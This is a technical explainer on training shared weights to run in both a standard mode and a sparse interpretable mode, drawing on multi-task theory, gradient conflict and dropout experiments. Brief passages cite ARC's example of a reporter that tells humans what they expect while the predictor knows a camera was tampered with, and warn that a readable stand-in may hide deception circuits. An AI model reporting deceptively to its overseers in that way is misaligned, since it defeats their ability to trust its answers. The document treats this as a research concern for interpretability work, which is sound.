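# Training one set of weights to run as both a standard and an interpretable network

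## The proposal and the questions it raises

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its units are arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, using its weights in a given way.

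Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text and measured in nats. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model's perplexity is 4, the same as for a uniform random guess among four tokens. Adding a fixed number of nats to the loss multiplies perplexity by a fixed factor, so an extra 0.05 nats always raises perplexity by about 5%.

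This procedure doesn't reward a network for being easy to follow. Anyone with access can print out every weight and activation, but these are hard to interpret because a single unit is typically polysemantic, meaning it responds to many unrelated things, and an output depends on thousands of units at once. The proposal is to train one set of weights to run in two modes. The standard mode has no restriction, while the interpretable mode, called the twin, has a restriction that should make the computation easier for people to follow.

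### A layer of eight units

Take a layer with eight units, all of which feed one number in the next layer, say the score for the word "eat". On some input the layer looks like this:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Contribution | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

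The standard mode adds all six contributions and gets a score of 2.1. The interpretable mode keeps only the two largest activations, those of units 1 and 4, sets the rest to zero and gets 2.3. A person explaining the interpretable mode's score therefore has to account for two contributions instead of six.

Let x be a layer's input, A its incoming weights and B its outgoing weights. The standard mode computes B·ReLU(Ax), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The interpretable mode computes B·TopK(ReLU(Ax)), where TopK keeps only the K largest values. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built small language models with layers of the second form. In the model they study most closely, 8 of 8,192 units per layer stay active. Their sparse models have no standard mode, whereas the twin proposal would run the same A and B in both modes.

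Training can either minimize a joint loss, L(standard) + λ·L(interpretable), where λ sets the weight of the interpretable loss, or pick a mode at random at each step. Either way, both modes change the shared weights. For the input above, the restricted pass corrects only the weights of units 1 and 4, while the full pass corrects those of all six active units. If the two losses push unit 1's outgoing weight in opposite directions, training has to settle on a value in between, and one or both modes may perform worse as a result. Giving each mode a few private parameters, such as separate normalization statistics, can reduce the conflict.

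Keeping few units active is only one possible restriction, and it does not guarantee that the network will be interpretable. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that sparsity stops being a good proxy for interpretability when training optimizes for it strongly enough. Two active units are easier to list than six, but researchers still need separate tests of whether either one corresponds to anything a person would recognize.

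### Why anyone would want a second mode

Most interpretability work tries to explain a network after it has been trained, and the explanations are partial. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can measure what the rewriting leaves out by putting the rewritten activations back into the model and letting it continue. Sharkey and colleagues report that when this was done to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, its loss rose to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Much of the error is predictable from the original activations, so it isn't just noise. Circuits, the small parts of a network that suffice for one behaviour, also give incomplete explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a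 circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

The other established approach is to build the network to be interpretable from the start. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes one way to do this, which is to force most of the weights to zero so that each neuron connects to only a few neurons in the next layer. Models built to be interpretable have usually performed worse than ordinary ones, although recent models such as Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), have come closer to matching them.

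A twin network would arguably avoid the main drawback of each approach. Its restricted pass runs on the network's own weights, so nobody has to fit a dictionary to them after training, and its unrestricted pass remains available when performance matters. Both benefits depend on whether one set of weights can do well on both training losses.

### ARC's worry about the predictor

Doubts about this step predate the experiments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), on how to get an AI system to reveal what it has worked out about the world. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. A second part, the reporter, shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions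 such as whether the diamond is still there. The danger is that the reporter gives the answer a human would give after watching the video, even when the predictor's computation reflects that a thief has tampered with the camera.

ARC treats this problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker looks for any plausible situation in which the strategy fails. One such situation, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the proposal.

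In the online discussion of the report, a reader asked whether one could train the predictor so that interpretability tools work better on it. The reader suspected that dropout, which switches off random units during training, and L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, make networks harder to interpret by pushing them to spread each concept over many neurons. The person who replied for ARC was open to changing how the predictor is trained but very wary of changing its regularization. In the worst case, such a change could badly hurt the predictor's performance, and ARC's rules require anyone who alters the predictor's loss to be able to argue that this won't happen. Polysemantic neurons may also perform better, in which case a method has to cope with them. The person replying therefore preferred techniques that disentangle such neurons to ones that discourage them.

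The reader agreed that interpretable models must stay competitive but was more hopeful. They pointed to work that recovers the benefits of dropout by adding a loss term and noise in the weight updates, which would make it unnecessary to remove units at random. They also cited the human brain, which performs very well yet seems more interpretable than experience with deep learning would suggest.

The joint loss is the kind of change ARC had in mind. ARC's worry applies even if nobody runs the interpretable pass after training, because the pass has already shaped the weights. But ARC argues only that damage cannot be ruled out, and does not estimate how much is usual. A series of experiments that found little damage would not satisfy the breaker in ARC's game, though it would matter a lot to a developer deciding whether to try the method.

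### Regularizer or deployment mode

The twin could serve in two ways, and the evidence for one often says little about the other.

When the interpretable pass serves as a regularizer, it runs only during training. Its loss pushes the weights toward a readable arrangement, and the developer then drops the restriction and ships an ordinary network. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) did this with small language models. It trained them on the sum of two losses, one from a full pass and one from a pass that kept only the units selected by learned gates, and removed the gates after training. An older, related method, described in the essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, trains networks so that a decision tree can roughly imitate them. These networks did much better than plain decision trees on the same task but took nearly twice as long to train. The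 extracted tree still only approximates what the network does.

As a deployment mode, the interpretable pass remains available in the finished model, and an operator can switch to it. The operator could use the interpretable mode to answer cases that call for review, where somewhat worse answers are acceptable if people can trace them. Or the standard mode could produce all the answers while people study the interpretable mode to learn how the model works. The second option is more attractive because it doesn't reduce performance in use, but it assumes that the two modes reach their answers in the same way.

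### What one would have to show

The proposal raises three questions, and a network can do well on one and fail another. Does the standard mode keep its performance? Does the interpretable mode still predict text or classify images acceptably under its restriction? Does understanding one mode explain the other?

Getting good performance from the standard mode alone is easy. With λ close to zero, the twin has little effect on the standard mode, but the twin is then probably useless. Getting both modes to perform well is harder, and even then the twin may not explain the standard mode. In the eight-unit layer, suppose that unit 8 had an outgoing weight of −30 instead of 1.0. Its small activation of 0.1 would then contribute −3.0. The full sum would fall to −1.0, while the restricted sum, which leaves out unit 8, would stay at 2.3. Someone who had studied only the restricted pass would understand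 the twin but be wrong about the standard mode, which is the one people actually use. Training both modes on the same text discourages such cases on that text, but it is less clear whether it does so on unfamiliar inputs.

Barez and colleagues discuss the general form of this difficulty as the "proxy fidelity problem", in which two networks give the same output by different internal algorithms. If researchers search a readable stand-in for circuits that produce deception and find none, the original may still have them. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of a network that matched the original on familiar data matched it less well on a new kind of data. Unlike these stand-ins, a twin shares the original's weights, which is a reason to expect more overlap in mechanism, but that overlap has not yet been shown.

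How much each question matters depends on how the twin is used. If it serves as a regularizer, its performance matters little because nobody will run it, and researchers can check directly whether the finished standard network became more readable. If people use the twin's own answers, they don't need it to explain the standard mode. If they study the twin to decide whether to trust the standard mode, the answer to all three questions has to be yes.

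### Which passes existing methods train and deploy

Few experiments test the proposal directly, but engineers have for years run different kinds of forward pass on the same weights, mostly to save computation or prevent overfitting. The methods differ in which passes they use during training and which they use afterwards.

| Method | Passes in training | Passes in use | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
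| Dropout | Full network with random units removed | Full pass | Regularizer |
| Self-ablation (Ferrao and colleagues) | Full pass and a pass with selected units | Full pass | Regularizer |
| Quantization-aware training | Pass with coarsely rounded numbers | The same rounded pass | Deployment mode, restricted side only |
| Multi-exit networks | Passes that stop at several depths, including the last layer | Any of them | Deployment mode |
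| Slimmable networks | Passes at several widths, including the full one | Any of them | Deployment mode |

Dropout trains a network with parts missing and deploys it whole, so it shows whether a standard mode can tolerate, or even benefit from, such training, but not whether a restricted mode is any good in use. It is also a poor model of a readable pass. Ferrao and colleagues stress that dropout removes units at random and so encourages redundancy, whereas their gates select units by learned relevance and encourage specialization. The benefit also may not carry over to large language models, which are the models people most want to understand. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), developers of these models leave dropout out because a model that sees its training text only once overfits very little.

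Quantization-aware training rounds the network's numbers to a few bits during the forward pass, so that the weights adapt to the coarse arithmetic of the cheap hardware on which the model will run. Because the model is deployed with the same restriction it was trained under, the results help show whether a network can adapt to a restriction, but not what happens to an unrestricted mode sharing the same weights.

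Multi-exit networks have additional output layers partway through, so that a run can stop early, and slimmable networks can run with only a fraction of the units in each layer. Both train and deploy several passes, which makes them the closest match to the twin as a deployment mode. Running a network at half width, with rounded numbers or only to an early exit does not make it noticeably easier to read, but these methods can provide evidence on how much performance each mode loses relative to the others and how often two modes agree.

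### What to compare a shared network with

To tell whether sharing weights hurts performance, one must compare the network with a standalone baseline, a network of the same size trained for one mode only. A twin needs two baselines, an ordinary network for the standard mode and a network trained only under the restriction for the interpretable mode. If the twin's restricted pass and its standalone counterpart do equally badly, the poor performance comes from the restriction rather than the sharing.

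The interpretable network and its baseline have to be the same size because larger networks generally reach lower loss, so a smaller baseline can hide any performance lost to interpretability. The language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) share a backbone and a training setup, but the interpretable ones have between 4.92 and 9.78 million parameters, fixed buffers included, against 4.21 million for the baseline. The largest is more than twice the baseline's size, so equal loss would not show that interpretability did not reduce performance. Private parameters raise the same issue on a smaller scale.

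The baseline has to train for the same number of steps as the shared network because loss keeps falling as training goes on. A baseline trained for fewer steps would understate how much sharing weights raises the loss, and one trained for more would overstate it. A joint loss needs two forward passes per step, so a baseline with equal steps uses roughly half the computation. A developer with a fixed compute budget would therefore also want to see a baseline trained with the same total computation. If each step instead trains only one mode, the standard mode gets fewer training steps than its baseline, and any resulting increase in loss should be counted as an effect of sharing.

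Korznikov and colleagues show how to control for much of this. They trained 35 models with different layer widths and numbers of active units, keeping the number of training steps, random seed and data order the same. They then compared their main sparse model with three dense ones, the narrowest of which serves only as a minimal reference. The comparison with the dense model of equal width isolates the effect of the restriction, since nothing else differs. The dense model of equal loss is much narrower, and it shows how readable an ordinary network is at the same performance. Measuring how much sharing weights raises the loss requires models of equal width, because a comparison between networks chosen for equal loss cannot show how much loss the restriction added.

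## What theory says about two losses on the same weights

One can write the joint loss so that the weights on the two modes add up to one:

L(θ) = (1 − λ)·L_standard(θ) + λ·L_interpretable(θ)

Here θ stands for all the shared weights, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Adding μ times the interpretable loss to an unweighted standard loss gives the same best weights as the joint loss when λ = μ/(1 + μ). Training moves the weights against the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each weight. A developer can instead train one mode at each step, choosing the interpretable mode with probability λ. This gives the same gradient as the joint loss on average, but with more noise.

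### When sharing costs nothing

Neither loss can fall below its own minimum, so the joint loss can't fall below (1 − λ)·min L_standard + λ·min L_interpretable. It reaches this bound only at weights that minimize both losses. If such weights exist, they also minimize the joint loss for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, and each mode matches a perfectly trained standalone baseline. If none exist, at least one mode must do worse than its baseline, and λ determines how the extra loss is divided between the two modes.

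Two losses are more likely to share a minimum when the network has more weights than the data require. If a network with n weights must fit d training examples exactly, each example puts one equation on the weights, which leaves n − d free dimensions. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that the zero-loss settings of a smooth network, if any exist, typically form a surface of n − d dimensions. A second mode adds another d equations. By the same count, a network with 1,000 weights and 300 examples has a 700-dimensional surface of perfect settings for each mode and a 400-dimensional overlap.

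But counting dimensions doesn't show that the overlap exists. In a network with two weights, the lines θ₁ = 0 and θ₁ = 1 each leave one dimension free but never meet. Large language models are also far from meeting the assumptions behind this count, since they usually train on more tokens than they have weights and can't predict text perfectly.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) gives exact results for a linear network that learns k tasks, which share a layer of q units but have separate output weights. If q is at least k, every task reaches its lowest possible loss, however one weights the losses, because each task can have its own unit. If q is smaller, the tasks must share units, and lowering one task's loss can raise another's. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses then can't in general reach every Pareto optimum, meaning every setting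 at which no task can improve without another getting worse. The paper's example has three tasks and one shared unit. With two tasks and one shared unit, the attainable pairs of losses lie on an ellipse and a weighted sum can reach every trade-off. A twin has two losses, so it need not have this problem, though it might in a nonlinear network.

The two modes of a twin, however, predict the same labels from the same inputs, so they aren't really two tasks. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) derives a limit on the information that a shared representation gives about each task's labels. Summed over the tasks, this information can't exceed the representation's capacity C plus the redundancy of the labels. Unrelated tasks therefore compete for capacity, while related ones can reuse the same bits. In a twin, the two sets of labels are identical, so their redundancy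 is the whole entropy H of the labels. The limit becomes 2I ≤ C + H, where I is the information that the representation gives about the labels. This adds no constraint, because I can never exceed either C or H anyway. Any conflict in a twin has to come from computing the same answer in two different ways, which this theory doesn't cover because it assumes that all tasks read one representation.

For a layer that keeps the K largest activations, one can remove that conflict by brute force. Take a network R with m units, trained for the restricted pass, and a network S with n units, trained for the full pass. Build a wide layer from three groups of units:

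- a copy of R with its incoming weights multiplied by a large factor and its outgoing weights divided by the same factor, which leaves each contribution unchanged
- a second copy of R at its original scale, with the signs of its outgoing weights reversed
- a copy of S

In the full pass, the two copies of R cancel, so the output matches S. In the restricted pass, the scaled-up units have the largest activations, so the output matches R, provided R has at least K active units on that input. A layer of 2m + n units can therefore match both smaller networks without any trade-off.

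This doesn't prove that sharing weights leaves performance intact, because a standalone baseline with the same 2m + n units may well outperform S. It also shows that an interpretable network obtained without hurting the standard one might be of little use, because someone who studied the restricted pass would learn all about R and nothing about S. The eight-unit layer, in which unit 8 had a small activation but an outgoing weight of −30, was a milder case of the same problem.

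*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) proves that when the shared layer of a linear network has at least as many units as there are tasks, there is an optimum at which each task's solution is the one it would have reached alone. The tasks then neither interfere with nor help each other, and Wu and colleagues conclude that forcing any transfer requires limiting the shared capacity. This is a problem for using a twin as a regularizer, because spare capacity protects the standard mode's performance partly by letting training leave that mode unchanged.

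Experiments support at least the direction of the effect. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, a 2021 study that trained networks on several kinds of images, found less interference in larger networks, though each further increase in size helped less.

### One weight, two losses

When the two losses have no common minimum, the size of the damage depends on λ. For example, a network with one weight θ might have a standard loss of θ²/2 and an interpretable loss of (θ − 1)²/2. The standard loss is lowest at θ = 0 and the interpretable loss at θ = 1. The slope of the joint loss is (1 − λ)θ + λ(θ − 1) = θ − λ, so the joint optimum is θ = λ.

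| λ | Standard loss, λ²/2 | Interpretable loss, (1 − λ)²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.490 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1, the standard loss rises by 0.005 and the interpretable loss falls by 0.095, nineteen times as much. For small λ, the increase is roughly proportional to λ² and the decrease to λ, because the standard loss is flat at its minimum, while the interpretable loss has a nonzero slope there.

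The same holds with many weights. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the standard loss at its minimum, and g the gradient of the interpretable loss at that point. For small λ, the optimum shifts by about −λH⁻¹g. This raises the standard loss by about (λ²/2)·gᵀH⁻¹g and lowers the interpretable loss by about λ·gᵀH⁻¹g, so the rise is about λ/2 times the fall. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) uses the same approximation to estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

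The result assumes that the standard mode starts at a minimum, that both losses are smooth there, and that H is positive definite, which means that the standard loss curves upward in every direction. It also assumes that training ends at the nearby joint optimum. Even when improving the twin barely raises the standard loss, the improvement may be too small to use. At λ = 0.1, the twin's loss is 0.405, which is most of what it was without any training.

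The trade-off is smaller along directions where the standard loss is flatter. If the standard loss is only 0.01·θ²/2, then at λ = 0.1 the joint optimum moves to θ ≈ 0.92. The twin's loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.003, and the standard loss rises by about 0.004. Cooper shows that a network with n weights and d examples, where n is much larger than d, has n − d completely flat directions at a typical zero-loss minimum. Moving along these directions can lower the twin's loss, but only if they affect it.

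Private parameters can remove the conflict. If the twin has an offset b that only it uses, its loss becomes (θ + b − 1)²/2, and both losses are zero at θ = 0 and b = 1, whatever the value of λ. But this offset amounts to a second weight, so the two modes no longer share anything that matters. A real network would have far fewer private parameters than shared ones, and they would help only with certain disagreements. Suppose there are two shared weights, the standard mode is best at (0, 0), and the twin can add one offset b to both. Setting b = 1 removes the conflict if the twin is best at (1, 1), but no offset helps if it is best at (1, −1). In networks that run at several widths, the usual private parameters are separate normalization statistics. These rescale and shift whole units, so they can fix only disagreements of that kind.

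### Gradient conflict

During training nobody knows where the two minima are, but one can compute the gradients of both losses at each step and compare their directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, g₁·g₂/(‖g₁‖‖g₂‖), which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine is negative. In that case, a small step down the gradient of one loss raises the other loss.

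Their remedy, gradient projection, removes the conflicting part. When the cosine is negative, it replaces g₁ by

g₁ − (g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖²)·g₂

and treats g₂ likewise, using the original g₁. With g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1), the new gradients are (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2). Each is now perpendicular to the other loss's original gradient, and training uses their sum, (1.6, 3.2), instead of the plain sum (2, 2).

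At a joint optimum the weighted gradients cancel, so (1 − λ)g_standard = −λ·g_interpretable. Either both gradients are zero, which is free sharing, or they point in exactly opposite directions. A cosine of −1 can therefore mean that training has found the best available compromise. Yu and colleagues also write that conflict between gradients does no harm on its own. They expect trouble when it coincides with a large difference in the gradients' sizes and high curvature, because a step that looks good for the dominant task can then overshoot and hurt the other task more than expected.

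Projection can stop training too early. In the one-weight example, the gradients are θ and θ − 1, which have opposite signs when θ is between 0 and 1. Projection cancels both, so training stops as soon as θ enters that interval, regardless of λ. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this for two convex losses: projection leads either to the optimum or to a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. They argue that the noise in real training makes an exact −1 unlikely, and they report large gains on robot-control tasks. Later results were less favourable. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) questions whether special optimizers reach better trade-offs than a weighted sum, and Hu and colleagues cite several experiments in which well-tuned weighted sums did as well or better.

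Some theory supports using the cosine between two tasks' gradients to judge how well the tasks fit together. Khan proves that in a linear model with Gaussian data, the cosine at the start of training has the same sign as the correlation between the tasks' labels, once one corrects the gradients for correlations among the inputs. This result concerns labels at initialization, so it doesn't establish that conflict during training predicts how well the finished network will do.

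In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues tested that prediction in September 2026. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to produce coloured 5 × 5 grids from descriptions and to answer questions about such grids. Both tasks used all 3.2 million parameters. The main experiment had 63 runs, covering seven ways of combining the gradients, three mixtures of the tasks and three random seeds. They measured the average of the two tasks' final accuracies.

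Gradient conflict a quarter of the way through training predicted this outcome poorly. The rank correlation was −0.15 for the cosine over all parameters and −0.20 for the average size of the conflict, and both 95% intervals included zero. In a separate analysis by layer, one of the six transformer blocks showed a correlation of −0.36, which could be chance given the number of measures tested. The worst method failed completely at producing grids, yet its average final cosine was 0.002, close to the 0.001 for simply adding the gradients.

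In 12 further runs, Jiang and colleagues removed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the component of one gradient that lay along the other. Removing all of it lowered average accuracy by 0.002, while runs that differed only in random seed varied by 0.037.

Other measurements did better. The final training loss had a correlation of −0.93 with the outcome, which is unsurprising since the two measure nearly the same thing, but the loss a quarter of the way through training already had a correlation of −0.42. Across all checkpoints, the effective rank of the network's internal features (roughly the number of independent directions they use) had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy at the same checkpoint.

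With 63 runs, the audit could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.36, so a weak relationship remains possible. More importantly, the gradients were almost perpendicular before the intervention. The average conflict was 0.005 on a scale that goes up to 1, so there was very little to remove, and the experiment can't show what happens when a twin's two losses conflict strongly. Still, comparing each mode's loss with that of its standalone baseline at the same step is a better way to monitor a twin than watching the cosine.

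### A second pass as a penalty

For a twin that serves only as a regularizer, it helps to rearrange the joint loss:

L = L_standard + λ·(L_interpretable − L_standard)

Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gap between the standard and interpretable modes. The effect of the second pass on the network depends on which weights make this gap small.

Dropout is the case in which one can work out the penalty exactly. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, derive its effect on linear regression, where the prediction for example i is ŷᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ. Keep each input with probability p, set it to zero otherwise, and divide the kept inputs by p so that the average prediction stays the same. Each term wⱼxᵢⱼ then becomes wⱼxᵢⱼ/p with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. Its mean is still wⱼxᵢⱼ, and its variance is wⱼ²xᵢⱼ²(1 − p)/p. The expected squared error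 of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Since the inputs drop out independently, their variances add up, and over all examples the expected loss is

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + ((1 − p)/p)·Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²

The first sum is the ordinary loss of the full pass. The second is a penalty on large weights, strongest for weights on inputs that tend to be large. Mixing full and dropout passes with weight λ multiplies the penalty by λ, so in this model λ = 0.25 with p = 0.5 is the same as pure dropout with p = 0.8.

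This penalty favours spreading a computation out. Suppose two inputs are always both 1 and the target is always 2, so any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. With p = 0.5, the penalty per example is 4 for the weights (2, 0) but only 2 for (1, 1). Dropout therefore favours (1, 1), although a person would find (2, 0) easier to follow because it uses a single input. In the discussion of ARC's report, a reader suspected that dropout spreads concepts over many neurons, which is correct in this simple case.

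What dropout favours depends on the type of prediction. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) studies logistic regression, which predicts the probability qᵢ of a yes-or-no label. There the penalty on wⱼ² is approximately proportional to Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)xᵢⱼ². This penalty is small when an input is usually zero and the predictions are confident when it isn't, so dropout favours rare but useful inputs. In a simulation with 50 such inputs and 1,000 irrelevant ones, dropout reached 73% accuracy on the cases where a rare input was active, compared with 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Someone might find a model that relies on these rare inputs easier to explain, but that would be a side effect.

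The loss on the pass that keeps the K largest activations also affects which weights training favors. Let e be the target minus the full pass's score, and let d be the sum of the contributions that the restricted pass leaves out. The restricted pass's error is e + d, so its squared error minus the full pass's is d² + 2ed. When the full pass is exactly right, this penalty is d². In the original eight-unit layer, the omitted contributions are −0.2, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1, so d is −0.2 and the penalty is 0.04. With the weight of −30 on unit 8, d would be −3.3 and the penalty 10.89, so on inputs like this one the joint loss does discourage that kind of hidden dependence.

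But the penalty applies to the sum of the omitted contributions, so contributions of −3 and 3 add nothing to it, even though they may not cancel on another input. The penalty pushes the two passes to agree, and agreement produces readable structure only to the extent that the restriction does.

### What these models leave out

Real networks are nonlinear, and a restriction can make the interpretable loss jump. As the activation of unit 7 in the original eight-unit layer rises from 0.8 to just over 2.0, the full score falls gradually. The restricted score stays at 2.3 until unit 7 overtakes unit 4, then drops at once to 0.5. The small-λ approximation doesn't hold across such a jump. Rounding causes a similar difficulty, which quantization-aware training gets around with an artificial gradient called the straight-through estimator.

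The models also describe where the best weights are, but not whether training reaches them. Let the standard loss be θ²(θ − 1)², which is zero at both θ = 0 and θ = 1, and keep (θ − 1)²/2 for the twin. Both losses are zero at θ = 1. But if training starts at θ = 0 with λ = 0.1, it stops at θ ≈ 0.06, where the standard mode loses about 0.004 and the twin's loss is still 0.44. For any λ above 0.2, the barrier in the combined loss disappears and training reaches θ = 1. A larger λ is then better for both modes, the opposite of what the one-weight example showed. It may therefore matter a lot whether a developer trains both modes from the start or adds the twin to a finished network.

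Finally, the calculations assume that training runs until it brings no further improvement, but real developers have a fixed amount of computation. Suppose the last tenth of an ordinary run lowers the standard loss by 0.02 nats. A developer who gives a tenth of the steps to the twin could end with a standard loss about that much higher, even if the two losses have a common minimum. This increase is proportional to λ, so for small λ it can easily exceed the increase that is proportional to λ². Running both passes at every step is worse in this respect, because it roughly halves the number of steps however small λ is. The estimate assumes that training the twin does not improve the standard mode. Since both modes use the same weights to predict the same text, some of that training should carry over and make the real increase smaller.

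## Experiments on random removal: dropout and skipped layers

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) proposed dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Co-adapted units are useful only in combination with specific others, for example because one corrects another's mistakes. Dropout removes a random half of the units on each training example, which breaks up most of these combinations, so training favours units that are useful in many different combinations.

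### The deployed network never runs in training

Dropout works on units inside a network as it did on the inputs in the regression example. It keeps each unit with probability p and divides the kept activations by p. The forward pass and the gradient use only the kept units, so the weights of a dropped unit get no gradient from that example. Each example gets a new random mask. Most later papers state the dropout rate, 1 − p, so a rate of 0.1 drops about a tenth of the units.

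In the original eight-unit layer, the full score was 2.1. With p = 0.5, a mask that keeps units 1, 2, 5 and 7 leaves contributions that add up to 1.2, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2.4. A mask that keeps units 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives 1.4. Across all 256 possible masks the average is exactly 2.1.

After training, every unit stays on and the division by p stops. No training step has run the network in this form, since even a mask that happened to keep all eight units would have given 4.2 rather than 2.1. Srivastava and colleagues note that training therefore follows the gradients of networks other than the final one, and typically takes two to three times as long as ordinary training.

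They explain the full network's good performance by averaging. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, each defining a smaller network that shares its weights with the others. Averaging the predictions of many different networks usually works better than using one, and the full pass approximates that average in a single run. The match is exact for the score above but approximate when the signal passes through further nonlinear layers. To check the approximation, Srivastava and colleagues classified handwritten digits by averaging the predictions of randomly masked networks. They needed about 50 masks per image to match the full pass, and more masks improved the results only slightly, well within one standard deviation.

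A twin that keeps the K largest activations always keeps the same units for given weights and a given input, so its full pass isn't an average of passes run during training. Its standard mode therefore needs its own loss.

A variant called R-Drop runs each example under two random masks and adds a penalty when the two outputs differ. In linear regression with a squared penalty, this added term has the same form as dropout's own penalty on large weights, because the expected squared difference between two independently masked predictions is twice the variance of one. R-Drop makes the masked passes more alike but still doesn't train the full pass directly.

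### Early gains on small data sets

In 2014, Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout helped on every data set they tried. It cut the error rate from 3.95% to 2.55% on photographs of house numbers, and from 43.48% to 37.20% on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories. With dropout, a network with more than 65 million weights reached 0.95% error on handwritten digits after training on only 60,000 images, compared with 1.60% for the best standard network in their comparison.

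Dropout helped less with sorting newswire articles, where it reduced the error from 31.05% to 29.62%. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that overfitting was less of a problem there because the network had more than 200,000 training examples. They also trained one digit classifier on different amounts of data. With 100 or 500 images, dropout brought no improvement, since the network could memorize them despite the noise. With more images, the gain grew and then shrank.

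These results show that a network can do better in its standard mode after training only on restricted passes. They come from a time when networks were large relative to their data, and language models often are not.

### Skipping whole layers

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, removed layers instead of units. They used residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so skipping a block passes the input on unchanged. Their 110-layer network had 54 blocks. The probability of keeping a block fell steadily from nearly 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, so about 40 blocks ran on an average training step. After training, all 54 ran, with each block's output multiplied by the probability of keeping that block.

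On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, skipping layers reduced the error from 6.41% to 5.25% and training time by about a quarter. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, the error was 21.98% with skipping and 21.78% without. These results fit the idea that random removal helps mainly by reducing overfitting, but Huang and colleagues also attribute the benefit to stronger gradients reaching the early layers when the network is shorter. Ordinary dropout gave practically no improvement on their 110-layer network, so a result for one kind of removal may not hold for another.

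*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) applies random layer skipping to transformers under the name LayerDrop. It also covers removing layers after training so that a developer can deploy a shallower model. Because the weights have already adapted to missing layers, this model is more likely to work than one made by removing layers from an ordinary network.

Random skipping, however, gives any particular shallow network very little training. If a model has 12 layers and each is dropped with probability 0.2, a specific set of six layers runs alone about once in 60,000 passes. That network depends almost entirely on what carries over from training other combinations of layers. A twin with one fixed restriction would get all of the restricted training.

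### Language models that see their data once

Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps language models trained for a single epoch (one pass through the data). They trained BERT, which fills in hidden words, at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They also trained Pythia, which predicts the next token, at sizes of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For Pythia, they mainly compared rates of 0 and 0.3, and they included 0.15 in a further sweep.

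The models without dropout had lower language-modelling loss. They also did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and, after further training for the task, on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. Liu and colleagues plot the losses without tabulating them, so it is hard to state precisely how much dropout raised the loss in nats. The main Pythia comparison is also a fairly severe test, since its dropout rate of 0.3 is three times the 0.1 common in earlier language models.

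They then tried early dropout, which applies dropout only at the start of training and is meant to help models that underfit. This also gave worse results than no dropout, even though the rest of the training used the full network.

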